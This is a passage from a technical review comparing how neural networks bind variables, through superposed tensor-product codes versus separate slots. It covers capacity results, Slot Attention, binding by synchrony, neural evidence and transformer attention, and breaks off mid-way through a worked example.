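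The strongest argument for superposition is probably that nobody has to decide the number of items in advance. The same vector can hold three bindings almost perfectly or 50 fairly well. A vector divided into slots can do this only if some mechanism changes the slot boundaries.

### Capacity results from 2025 and 2026

In *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025), Angioli, Kymn and colleagues tested codes whose elements are integers from 0 to 3, 7 or 15. Binding adds corresponding elements and wraps round to 0 after the highest value (with only two values, this is XOR). In vectors of 500 elements that held sequences of 10 to 400 symbols, these codes beat binary ones by 25.5% in average accuracy. They also beat Gayler's scheme with 32 bits per element, although they need only 2 to 4. Complex numbers did slightly better but used 128 bits per element.

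This seems to contradict the finding that all schemes perform alike because Frady and colleagues count a complex number as two elements, while Angioli and colleagues count it as one. The saving in storage is still real, and the clock-face codes recovered the most information per stored bit.

*Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that learned vectors hold more role-filler pairs than random ones when the vectors are short, but that the advantage disappears above 512 dimensions. Frady and colleagues had earlier trained the input and output weights of a 1,000-unit network on the recall task and found no improvement over random codes. However, the symbols in their task were random. In real sentences, some fillers are much more likely than others in a given role, and a trained network could exploit that, so the formula is better as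 a benchmark for trained networks than as an upper limit on their capacity.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, determined how many pairs a memory can hold when every lookup has to succeed. Their memory is a d × d matrix, like a tensor product code, and each of n random keys must retrieve its own target from n candidates. They proved that, for large n, a matrix that does this exists if d² is above 2n ln n but not if it is below. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reaches the same threshold for a simplified version of the problem, using methods from statistical physics.

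A plain sum of outer products works when d² exceeds 8n ln n. The formula for superposed codes leads to the same figure, since 4 ln(D/2ε) is roughly 8 ln n when N = d², M = D = n, and we allow no more than about one error in n lookups. For 1,000 pairs, the two thresholds suggest matrices of about 118 × 118 and 235 × 235. The smaller matrix is enough only if it is fitted to all the pairs jointly, which Barnfield and colleagues do by going back to correct the associations that came out wrong. A network that binds each word as it arrives can't easily do that, so the plain sum is a more realistic guide to its capacity.

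Pence and colleagues consider storing 1,000 parse trees of depth 5 with 128-dimensional vectors. A tensor product needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers. A VSA needs only 128, but its signal-to-noise ratio is √(128/1,000), or about 0.36, which is too low to be usable. Their compromise represents each filler by a few short vectors, removes from them any overlap with the directions reserved for the context, and multiplies them into a tensor of fixed size. With two vectors of 100 numbers per filler, the memory has 10,000 cells, but each vocabulary entry takes only 200 numbers. Removing the overlap destroys information, so a network can test whether a given filler is in the memory but can't unbind it directly.

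### Why a good fit doesn't identify the scheme

All these ways of binding are versions of one calculation. Hiratani and Sompolinsky write it as

c_k = Σ_i Σ_j P_ijk a_i b_j

where P is a table of fixed numbers that determines how much the cell in row i and column j of the outer product contributes to output k. For element-by-element multiplication, P is 1 when i, j and k are equal and 0 otherwise. For circular convolution, it is 1 when i + j equals k, counting round from the end to the start. For the full tensor product, every cell has an output to itself.

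In each case the outputs are weighted sums of cells, which makes the step from grid to vector a linear map, W. A linear map gives the same result whether the network applies it to each product separately or to their total. Any code in the family therefore equals

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …)

which is a linearly transformed tensor product. This also covers codes that mark position by shuffling. We give each position its own role unit, and W applies the right shuffle to whatever filler is bound to it. Kanerva's codes fit only up to the majority vote, which isn't linear.

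McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, included such a map in their test of whether a network's internal vectors have this form, and found it necessary. With the map included, the test succeeds for every member of the family, a drawback McCoy and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. A good fit shows that the vectors behave like sums of filler-role products, but not whether the network uses circular convolution, element-by-element multiplication or the full tensor product.

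The compressed schemes have the same signal-to-noise ratio, so error rates don't settle the question either. Hiratani and Sompolinsky searched for the best possible table P and found one, related to the octonions (an eight-dimensional number system), that cuts the error for a single pair from 1/2 to 1/5. With many pairs in the vector, a table of random numbers did as well as any scheme they compared.

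How far W compresses the grid matters, though the choice of scheme may not matter much for most purposes. If W keeps every direction that the filler-role products span, a later layer can undo it and unbind as exactly as from the original tensor product. Otherwise, some bindings will interfere however the network reads them. Researchers can estimate the compression from the rank of the fitted map, which is the number of independent directions it preserves.

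## Binding by separate slots

A network can avoid interference by storing each filler in its own place, as computers do. When a program sets x to 5 and y to 8, the machine writes the numbers to two different memory locations. Only its location marks the 5 as the value of x, and the machine unbinds x by reading that location.

*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) points out that a computer gets binding automatically from its fixed registers (small stores that each hold one value), its addressable memory and its built-in operations. Researchers have debated for decades how a brain could bind variables, or how a network could learn to.

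### The case for registers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Relations between Variables* (2003) that the mind performs operations over variables, such as forming the past tense of any verb by adding -ed. He pictures a variable as a set of buckets and its value as their contents. If x is an amount of pocket change, it might have one bucket each for quarters, dimes, nickels and pennies. To copy x into y, we copy the contents of each of x's buckets into y's matching bucket. Computers copy numbers the same way, bit by bit, whether or not a particular bit has ever been 1 before. According to *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), programmers generally build a system's core operations to work independently of experience.

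Neural networks often lack this independence. Suppose a network learns to map 1010 to 1010, 0100 to 0100, 1110 to 1110 and 0000 to 0000, and we then test it on 1111. Almost everyone would answer 1111. A network with one unit per digit may answer 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every example. The usual learning rules change a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from the last input unit, which was always 0, never change. Whatever the network learned about the other digits is stored in other connections.

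Marcus accepts that networks can follow rules. If one unit represents a whole number by its level of activity, a single connection of strength 1 copies any number to the output, and a connection of strength 2 doubles it. (Such a network can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as people's telephone numbers.) But he argues that networks like this implement operations over variables, so they can't be an alternative to such operations.

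His evidence that people have such operations includes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new words, and attended longer when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe". But people don't always generalise this freely. When experimenters secretly distorted the feedback in a pointing task at one or two locations, people adjusted their pointing mainly near those locations.

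The infants' behaviour suggests that some mental operations work on any filler. But multiplication by a role vector also treats old and new fillers alike, so the behaviour isn't evidence for registers in particular. Marcus also left much of the mechanism unspecified. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) lists the gaps, which include the elementary operations on registers and what a register would look like in brain tissue.

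### What a slot is tied to

A slot can belong to a variable, as a register does, or to an object or a place. Greff and colleagues divide object slots into instance, sequential, spatial and category slots. A bank of units for a grammatical role is closest to a category slot, because each holds only one kind of content.

| Slot tied to | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role | one bank of units for the subject and another for the object | no room for a second subject |
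| Category | one slot for each type of object | no room for two objects of the same type |
| Spatial location | one vector for each patch of an image | an object changes slots when it moves |
| Place in a sequence | one vector per time step, as the network attends to one object after another | later layers may not have access to all the slots at once |
| Instance | object 1, object 2, object 3 | nothing about the slots determines which object goes where |

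The token positions of a transformer are slots too, tied to places in the text. Instance slots are the most flexible type, since any object can go in any slot and two cats are no harder to represent than a cat and a dog. They are also the hardest to fill, because identical slots will all pick up the same content unless the network takes the other slots into account when filling each one.

### Making a filler mean the same everywhere

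Suppose the pattern for cats is [1, 0, 2] in the subject bank and [3, 1, 0] in the object bank. The network can't turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" by swapping the contents of the two banks, because each pattern would mean something else in its new place. For the swap to work, the banks need a common format. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) gives the example of "black", which should mean the same in "black cat" and "black sedan" even if the brain represents animals and cars in widely separated areas.

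The standard solution in artificial networks is weight sharing, which uses the same connection strengths for every slot. A given input then produces the same pattern in every slot, and anything the network learns from one slot applies to the rest. A brain can't easily do this because each patch of cortex has its own synapses.

Marcus and colleagues describe Ken Hayworth's alternative, in which one large network links all the registers and each symbol is a stable state of the whole network. The patterns for "black" in two registers can then differ, as long as they belong to the same overall state. Gates on the connections control which registers send content and which receive it. The model uses only fairly plausible mechanisms, such as Hebbian learning and gating, but it predicts several specialised kinds of neuron, including some that detect equality.

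### Storing an address in place of a filler

Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, describe the problems with making a network learn a separate set of patterns for each role. The network duplicates resources and can't transfer what it learns about boys and girls as agents to boys and girls as patients. If "girl" never occurs as an agent during training, the network can't learn a pattern for "girl" as an agent.

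Their solution is to have each role's slot hold the address of a filler, like a pointer in a computer program. The model is based on the prefrontal cortex, which helps to hold information in working memory, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain. Anatomists have found stripe-like patches of prefrontal neurons with dense connections inside each patch and sparse ones between patches. In the model, the basal ganglia control when each stripe stores new content, maintains it or sends it out. The sentence "Bob ate steak" goes through these steps:

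1. The word "Bob" arrives with the label "agent", and the basal ganglia let one of the filler stripes, say stripe 1, store it.
2. The agent's role stripe stores the address "stripe 1".
3. The same happens for "ate", which goes into stripe 2 with its address in the verb's role stripe, and for "steak", which goes into stripe 3 with its address in the patient's.
4. When someone asks for the patient, the basal ganglia release the content of the patient's role stripe, "stripe 3". This signal makes them release the content of stripe 3, and the answer is "steak".

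Kriete and colleagues tested the model on three-role sentences in which any of ten words could fill each role. They trained it on 200 of the 1,000 possible sentences and compared it with three simpler networks. A standard recurrent network, which had no slots, did poorly on every test of generalisation. A network with ordinary memory stripes generalised to new sentences if its training had included each word in each role, but failed when a sentence combined two words that had never occurred together in training. Adding a gate that let only the requested stripe affect the answer fixed that problem. Only the full model, which used pointers, also generalised to words in roles they had not filled in training.

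The pointers help because the patient's role stripe has to learn addresses rather than words. Once it has learned to point to stripe 3, it can point to whatever stripe 3 contains. This works only if different words share stripes. If each word had its own stripe, a word that had never been a patient would have an address that the patient's role stripe had never stored, and the original problem would return. In the trained model, each filler stripe did come to represent several words.

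The model has clear limits. It can't nest pointers to arbitrary depth, and Kriete and colleagues specified the format of the addresses in advance. They also labelled every word with its role, which makes deciding where to store each word much easier.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, removed those labels. Their networks read short stories about a visit to a coffee shop and then answered questions such as who the poet was. The order of events varied, so the networks couldn't rely on a word's position. In one version, Chen and colleagues gave every character and item a new random vector in each story, so the networks couldn't have memorised the answers.

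Two of the four types of network tested learned to bind new fillers, and both had an extra memory. One wrote to a buffer of 128 slots. The other used a matrix of rapidly changing connections, which is much closer to a superposed code, so this kind of learning doesn't require slots. Both networks needed sufficiently varied training examples and failed when the structure of the stories changed too much.

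### Slot Attention

Vision models have to sort features into slots without role labels. A widely used method is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An ordinary vision network first turns the image into a set of feature vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each location. Slot Attention then groups them into a smaller set of instance slots, s₁, s₂ and so on:

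1. Draw a random starting vector for each slot. All the slots use the same Gaussian distribution, with a mean and spread that the network has learned.
2. Score every feature against every slot: M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j)/√D, where k and q are learned linear maps into D dimensions.
3. For each feature, apply a softmax over the slots: a_ij = e^(M_ij) / Σ_l e^(M_il). This turns the feature's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
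4. For each slot, take the weighted mean of the features: u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij, where v is another learned linear map.
5. Update each slot with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that combines the slot's old content with u_j. All slots share its weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

In Slot Attention, step 3 separates the objects because giving one slot more weight on a feature leaves less for the others. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 over the features, so every slot could focus on the same object.

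Suppose an image has only two features, a red patch and a blue patch. The red patch scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, while the blue patch scores 0 with A and 1 with B. After the softmax, the red patch has weights of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, and the blue patch has weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The weighted mean for A is then 77% red, and the one for B is 86% blue. If the update makes each slot more similar to its own patch, the next round separates the patches further.

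The random start is essential because slots that began with the same vector would get the same scores and updates, and would stay identical.

The network can learn which features belong together without being given the correct groupings. In one experiment, Locatello and colleagues trained it to reconstruct the image from the slots. A decoder turned each slot separately into a picture and a mask showing where that picture belonged, then combined the results. On synthetic scenes with up to six simple solid shapes, the masks matched the true objects with a score of 98.8%, where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. A baseline that computed the slots with an ordinary feedforward network, without shared weights or competition, scored 60.4%. Locatello and colleagues expected their model to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds. Many later versions reconstruct the features of a large pretrained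 vision model instead of the pixels.

Because the slots differ only in their random starting vectors, the number of slots can change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots and then used eleven on scenes with up to ten objects, and it still separated the objects well. This is the usual reply to the complaint that the number of slots is fixed, but someone still has to choose that number. With too few slots, objects have to share them. A model may also spread one object over several slots, which Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) call representation fragmentation in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*. Models for real photographs typically use seven slots for every image, and *MetaSlot* (2025) is one attempt to avoid a fixed number.

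### Slot models against large vision models

By 2025, slot models were far worse at their original task, finding objects, than segmentation models, which outline each object in an image. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects, the average overlap between true and predicted masks was 29.9% for the best slot model, 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for SAM. The comparison favours the segmentation models because they learn from images with outlines already marked, while slot models have to discover objects without them. But anyone who only needs to separate objects has little reason to use slot models.

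Rubinstein and colleagues then cut out each object and encoded it on its own, which gives one vector per object for any number of objects. This is still binding by separate slots, so their results count only against the way Slot Attention fills the slots. On a set of computer-generated images with misleading backgrounds, a classifier that used masks from HQES was 78.5% accurate, compared with 71.5% for masks from a slot model. Picking out the relevant object from all the masks remains a problem.

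Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth tested how useful slots are to a language model that answers questions about images. They compared several slot models with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. DINOv2 produces a vector for each patch of the image, so it has what Greff and colleagues call spatial slots rather than object slots. The language model received 196 vectors from DINOv2 and seven from each slot model.

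With the larger language model, the best slot model nearly matched DINOv2 on whether an object was present (82.7% against 83.3%). It did worse on general questions (69.9% against 74.9%) and at choosing between a correct caption and a wrong one that might, for example, swap two objects' attributes (83.2% against 88.1%). The caption test comes closest to testing binding, so this result is disappointing for object slots, though the cause may be that seven vectors hold too little detail. How well a slot model found objects was also a poor guide to its performance on these tasks. With the smaller language model, the slot model that found objects best did worse on all three than an older one.

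Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained small transformers to answer questions about synthetic scenes, using either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots computed from them. The test scenes contained only combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, that had never occurred in training. The "easy", "medium" and "hard" versions had progressively fewer combinations in the training data. These are the accuracies for one of their three synthetic worlds:

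| Question-answering model | Vision vectors | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 256 patches | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 layers | 7 slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| 5 layers | 256 patches | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| 5 layers | 7 slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

The differences were smaller in the other two worlds. With two layers, slots ranged from 0.3 points worse to 1.6 points better than patch vectors, and with five layers from 3.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. Slots also needed fewer training images and less computation. In one of those worlds, the patch vectors eventually beat slots by 3.5 points on the easy version, but used three times the computation.

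Having fewer vectors doesn't explain the benefit alone. When Kapl and colleagues used an ordinary attention layer to compress the patches into seven vectors, the two-layer model was less accurate in the world shown in the table than it was with the full set of patches. Slots seem to make information about objects easier for a small model to extract, though a larger model can often extract it from the patches.

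Kapl and colleagues also gave the question-answering model the true properties of every object, as if a perfect vision system had already filled the slots. In the same world, the model reached almost 100% on new combinations after training on the easy version, but struggled to reach 80% after training on the hard one. Even with perfect slots, the later layers must still learn, for example, that a material means the same thing on every shape.

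## When slots and superposed codes are the same, and what tells them apart

A tensor product representation is a sum of filler-role products, and its role vectors determine whether that sum behaves like a row of slots. Two roles and a 2 × 2 matrix are enough to show how.

### One sentence, three sets of roles

This example again uses "cats chase dogs" without the verb, but now cats = [1, 2] and dogs = [3, 1]. The matrix still has one row for each filler element and one column for each role element.

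Suppose each role has a unit of its own, so that subject = [1, 0] and object = [0, 1]. Engineers call such vectors, with a single 1 and otherwise only 0s, one-hot. Then:

- cats ⊗ subject = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]
- dogs ⊗ object = [[0, 3], [0, 1]]
- the sum is [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

The first column is the vector for cats and the second the vector for dogs. The network has added two products, but they occupy different cells, so the result is a row of slots. Smolensky called this a role register representation and found it in many earlier networks. One model of reading, for instance, had a separate copy of the same line-segment detectors for each of the four letters in a word. Greff and colleagues also note that one-hot roles turn a tensor product into instance slots.

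Rotating both role vectors by the same angle gives subject = [0.6, 0.8] and object = [−0.8, 0.6], which still have length 1 and are at right angles. The sum becomes [[−1.8, 2.6], [0.4, 2.2]]. Neither column is a word's vector any more, and all four units take part in both bindings. Yet multiplying the matrix by the subject vector returns exactly [1, 2], and by the object vector exactly [3, 1].

Each filler now has a subspace slot, a set of directions within the shared vector that no other role uses. If we write the four cells in a row, the subject's filler can move the vector only along [0.6, 0.8, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 0.6, 0.8]. The object's filler can move it only along [−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0] and [0, 0, −0.8, 0.6], which are at right angles to both. The bindings are orthogonal for any fillers, because the similarity of two bindings is (f · g)(r · s), which is zero whenever the roles are orthogonal.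 Neuroscientists often mean this arrangement when they write about slots. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, in *A tale of two algorithms*, describe working memory in the prefrontal cortex as controllable subspaces, which they call "activity slots".

The last case uses the overlapping roles from the earlier example, subject = [1, 0] and object = [0.6, 0.8], which give the sum [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]]. As before, the subject vector retrieves cats plus 0.6 of dogs, while the exact unbinding vector retrieves cats alone but amplifies noise. If every cell has independent noise of size σ and the roles have an overlap of c, exact unbinding leaves noise of size σ/√(1 − c²) in each element of the filler. This is 1.25σ here, compared with σ for the one-hot and rotated roles.

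Overlap between roles at first only makes the shared code more sensitive to noise, because an invertible linear map can still turn it back into a row of slots. Once there are more roles than role dimensions, no such map exists.

A code can use orthogonal transforms and still be superposed. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) describes a network that multiplies each slot by its own random orthogonal transform and then adds the results. Each transform rotates a slot without changing its length, but the rotated slots still share one space and are not at right angles to each other. After unbinding, the expected squared size of the interference is the sum of the squared sizes of all the other slots. If all slots are the same size, this equals the squared size of the signal when there are two slots, and is four times as large when there are five. The interference isn't equally strong in every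 direction, so a trained network has some chance of recovering useful information.

### When a rotation matters

Smolensky points out that networks with one-hot and distributed roles can behave identically if every unit's activity is a weighted sum of its neighbours' activities and the connections undergo the matching transformation. He lists three exceptions: local damage affects the two networks differently, the usual learning rules can learn different things, and the equivalence fails if units are nonlinear.

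If damage sets the top left cell to zero, cats changes from [1, 2] to [0, 2] in the one-hot code and dogs stays the same. In the rotated code, unbinding then gives [2.08, 2] for the subject and [1.56, 1] for the object, so both fillers change.

Many artificial networks use units whose activity can't fall below zero. Such units would turn the −1.8 in the rotated matrix into 0, with the same result as the damage, but would leave the one-hot matrix unchanged because it has no negative entries. Subspace slots are therefore equivalent to separate groups of units when a later layer reads them linearly, but not when each unit first applies a nonlinearity.

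### Slots in time

A slot can also be a moment in time. Von der Malsburg proposed that cells for the features of one object fire in step, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990) built a reasoning system on this idea in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*. Each active unit fires once per cycle, and units that fire in the same phase are bound together. For "John gave Mary a book", the unit for "giver" fires with the unit for John, "recipient" with Mary, and "given object" with the book.

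The network can then apply rules by passing firing phases from one role to another. A connection from "recipient" to "owner" and another from "given object" to "owned object" encode the rule that people own what they receive. "Owner" starts firing in Mary's phase and "owned object" in the book's, so the network has inferred that Mary owns the book. With further connections, it can infer that she can sell it. The time needed depends on the length of the chain of inferences, not on how many rules the network contains.

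This seems to have little to do with multiplying vectors, but Tesar and Smolensky (1994), in *Synchronous Firing Variable Binding is a Tensor Product Representation*, showed that it is another case of the same thing. They drew the network's activity as a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each phase. For "cats chase dogs", again without the verb, the grid is:

| Unit | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
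|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| subject | 1 | 0 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 |
| object | 0 | 1 |

If each name stands for a pattern in which only that unit is active, the grid equals

(cats + subject) ⊗ [1, 0] + (dogs + object) ⊗ [0, 1]

In this tensor product, the phases act as one-hot role vectors. A word and its grammatical role together fill a phase. The network binds *cats* to *subject* only indirectly, by giving them the same phase, and never multiplies one by the other. To find the subject, it determines when the subject unit fires and which word unit fires then.

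Tesar and Smolensky regard the use of time as a matter of implementation. We could give every phase its own copy of the units, and the grid would hold the same numbers. The indirect binding matters more because it changes how many numbers the code needs. With F fillers, R roles and N phases, the grid has N × (F + R) cells, whereas binding each filler directly to its role takes F × R. For 1,000 fillers, 100 roles and eight phases, the grid has 8,800 cells and direct binding takes 100,000.

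The number of phases in a cycle sets a hard limit on how many distinct individuals can be represented at once. If a cycle lasts P milliseconds and each pulse lasts W, then N = P/W phases fit without overlapping. Shastri and Ajjanagadde thought seven or eight was plausible for the brain. Bindings aren't limited in this way, since the book can be both "given object" and "owned object" in a single phase. But a unit that fires only once per cycle can't belong to two individuals. This is a problem for two red objects, an example from Greff and colleagues, because both need the unit for red.

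Tesar and Smolensky add that their analysis extends easily to overlapping firing patterns. Overlapping pulses correspond to overlapping role vectors, so a network could fit in more phases, but neighbouring phases would interfere with each other.

Some evidence from people fits binding by synchrony. In *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance*, Pagnotta, Santo-Angles and colleagues (2024) showed 26 people three coloured circles for a fifth of a second. After a two-second delay, the participants reported where each colour had been. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields from the participants' brains and looked for swap errors, in which someone gives one circle's location for another. About half a second into the delay, the phase of rhythms of 8 to 14 cycles per second was less consistent on trials with swap errors than on accurate trials. Trials with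 other errors did not differ significantly from accurate ones.

A model of binding by synchrony had predicted this. However, the measure captures how consistent the rhythm at each sensor is from trial to trial. It doesn't show that neurons for a colour fire in step with neurons for its location, which is the theory's central claim.

### Which errors to expect

Swap errors are informative because the two kinds of code differ in how easily noise can cause them. Suppose all fillers have length 1 and are at right angles, and the two roles have length 1 and an overlap of c. The codes for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" differ by

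(cats − dogs) ⊗ (subject − object)

which has a length of 2√(1 − c). The codes for "cats chase dogs" and "fish chase dogs" differ by (cats − fish) ⊗ subject, which has a length of √2 whatever the overlap. The more similar the roles, the closer a sentence lies to its own reversal, while its distance from sentences with new words stays the same.

If noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 affects every cell, the chance that a sentence's code ends up nearer to a given wrong sentence is:

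| Overlap of the roles | "dogs chase cats" | "fish chase dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 3.9% |

With orthogonal roles, a full swap is the rarer error. It becomes the more common one when the overlap exceeds 0.5.

Real swaps can also have another cause. A network with perfectly separate slots will swap fillers if it puts them in the wrong slots to begin with, and it may well make this mistake more often when the roles are similar. To tell the two causes apart, researchers can add noise after the network has stored the fillers, which should cause many swaps only if the roles overlap. This is easy to do in an artificial network but nearly impossible in a person.

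Overlap also helps a network generalise across roles, which may explain why a brain would tolerate it. A linear readout that detects cats as the subject responds to cats as the object with strength c. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) worked out the trade-off between this benefit and the risk of swaps, and looked for it in six macaques. The monkeys chose between two gambles shown one after the other on the left and right of a screen. The team analysed 929 neurons in five brain regions that respond to reward.

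In all five brain regions, the activity patterns for the values of the left and right gambles overlapped less than they would if the neurons ignored position. In four of the five, they still overlapped more than orthogonal patterns would. The monkeys' neurons thus seem to use a code somewhere between slots and a fully shared code. When the monkeys chose wrongly, their neural activity tended to look as if the left and right gambles had been swapped, but not as if the first and second had been.

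### What happens when items are added

The gradual loss of a superposed code and the sharp limit of slots are easy to confuse in an experiment, because the average accuracy of a slot memory also declines gradually as words are added. A memory with four slots that is given eight words and tested on one of them at random will be right about half the time. With 16 words, it will be right a quarter of the time.

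Researchers therefore have to look at individual items to tell the two apart. When slots are full, some items are stored as accurately as before and others are missing. Items in a superposed code all become less reliable as more are added, so a fifth item degrades the first four even if the code had room for it.

In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. People made more errors on longer lists. Most of the additional errors were confusions with other words on the list, and very few involved words from outside it. Interference between overlapping positions would produce this pattern, but so would people forgetting some positions and guessing among the words they still remembered. The result therefore shows that people lose bindings before they lose the words, but not how they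 store the bindings.

### Results that fit both accounts

Three findings that researchers may take as evidence for a superposed code are equally compatible with slots.

A good tensor product fit does not show whether a network uses slots or a superposed code, because a plain list of fillers is a special case of the linearly transformed tensor product that McCoy and colleagues fit to a network's internal vectors. Their fits were more than 99% accurate on average even for standard transformers that copied, reversed or interleaved short strings of letters. These transformers keep a vector for each letter, so each vector probably had to hold only one binding.

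The fitted role vectors don't show whether two roles overlap in the network either. If the vectors are linearly independent, we can replace them with one-hot vectors and adjust the linear map to compensate, without changing any prediction. To find out whether the roles overlap, researchers have to compare the patterns that their bindings produce in the network's own units.

Successful linear decoding also doesn't distinguish slots from superposed codes. Johnston and colleagues proved that, without noise, a linear decoder can recover both values at any overlap short of 1. Measuring how decoding errors grow with noise or with the number of items can help tell the two apart.

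Replacing a whole vector also can't show whether its bindings are separate. McCoy and colleagues count a fit as successful if the rest of the network still gives the right answer when it receives the fitted vector in place of the real one. This shows that the fitted vector contains what the network needs, but the test replaces all the bindings at once. To find out whether they are separate, researchers have to replace one binding and check the others.

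### A table of predictions

The table compares separate places, which are distinct groups of units or token positions, with two arrangements that hold bindings within one shared vector.

| Test | Separate places | Subspace slots (orthogonal roles) | Overlapping roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more items | No loss up to a limit, then whole items go missing | The same, with the number of role dimensions as the limit | Every item becomes less reliable |
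| Read out a role that resembles another | No confusion | No confusion | Confusion increases with the overlap |
| Disable a few neighbouring units | One binding suffers | Many bindings suffer a little | Many bindings suffer a little |
| Add noise to the stored vectors | Few swaps | Few swaps | Many swaps if the overlap is large |
| Copy one role's units or directions from another input | Only that filler changes | Only that filler changes | Traces of other fillers come along |
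| Apply a linear readout for one role to another, unadjusted | Fails unless moved to the other place | Fails | Works in proportion to the overlap |
| Fit a tensor product with a linear map | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Decode fillers linearly, with little noise | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if the roles are linearly independent |
| Replace everything at once | Behaviour follows the replacement | Behaviour follows the replacement | Behaviour follows the replacement |

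Slots in time match the first column except in how damage affects them. Disabling the unit for red removes red from whatever object has it. A disturbance would affect just one object only if it were confined to one point in the cycle.

No single row separates all three arrangements. Damage tests distinguish separate places from a shared vector, but not whether the roles in that vector overlap. Tests with noise or similar roles can detect that overlap, though they can't distinguish subspace slots from separate places, so an experiment needs at least one test of each kind. Researchers also have to specify which part of the network they are testing, because a transformer can keep different words at different token positions and still add several bindings together within each position's vector.

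## Transformer memory: separately stored tokens against one running sum

A language model that has read "x = red, y = blue, z = green" may need to recall the value of x thousands of words later. A standard transformer stores every token separately, while newer models that use linear attention add the tokens into one matrix. Removing the softmax function from the first design gives the second, so the two allow an unusually clean comparison of slots with a superposed code.

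### Slots that a query finds by content

For every token, an attention layer multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a key k, a value v and a query q. Later tokens match their queries against the key, and a successful match retrieves the value. The layer processes the current token in three steps:

1. Take the inner product of its query with the key of every token so far.
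2. Apply a softmax to turn these scores into weights.
3. Multiply each value by its weight and add up the results.

The output is Σ_j v_j e^(q·k_j) / Σ_j e^(q·k_j). Each layer has several "heads", which compute this in parallel with different matrices.

A standard attention layer keeps every earlier key and value, so its memory grows with the text. Each token position is a slot. The layer finds a slot by comparing the query with the content of each key, so the query doesn't have to specify a position.

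A key and its value are linked only by their shared position, just as a word and its grammatical role are linked by a shared firing phase in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network. The layer never multiplies the key by the value. In tensor product terms, each position is a one-hot role that both the key and the value fill. When one key matches the query far better than the rest, the softmax weights come close to that position's one-hot vector, and step 3 unbinds the value.

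### The same layer without the softmax

Linear attention drops the softmax and weights each value by its raw score, which gives Σ_j v_j (k_j · q). The query now multiplies every term in the same way, so the layer can do the addition first:

S = Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ, and the output is S q

Here v kᵀ is the outer product v ⊗ k. The layer adds one product to S for each new token and can then discard the key and the value. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this is Smolensky's tensor product representation, with values as fillers and keys as roles. It is also essentially the same as a type of network from the early 1990s, in which one network sets the connection strengths of another while reading the input. In Smolensky's scheme the modeller chose the roles in advance, whereas in linear attention training determines the keys,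 so a key need not correspond to a clear-cut role such as "subject" or "x".

With keys and values of 64 numbers each, standard attention stores 128 numbers per token in each head, while the running sum S always has 4,096. Both store the same amount after 32 tokens, and after 4,096 tokens standard attention stores 128 times as much.

### Three pairs, two with similar keys

Let red = [1, 0, 0], blue = [0, 1, 0] and green = [0, 0, 1], and suppose the keys for the three variables are x = [1, 0, 0], y = [0.6, 0.8, 0] and z = [0, 0, 1]. The keys for x and y have an overlap of 0.6, and z is at right angles to both. Then:

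- red ⊗ x = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0]]
- blue ⊗ y = [[0, 0, 0], [0.6, 0.8, 0], [0, 0, 0]]
- green ⊗ z = [[0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]]
- S = [[1, 0, 0], [0.6, 0.8, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

If each query equals the key it is meant to find, the two schemes return:

| Query | Running sum | Softmax | Softmax, query ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | red + 0.6 blue | 0.49 red + 0.33 blue + 0.18 green | 0.98 red + 0.02 blue |
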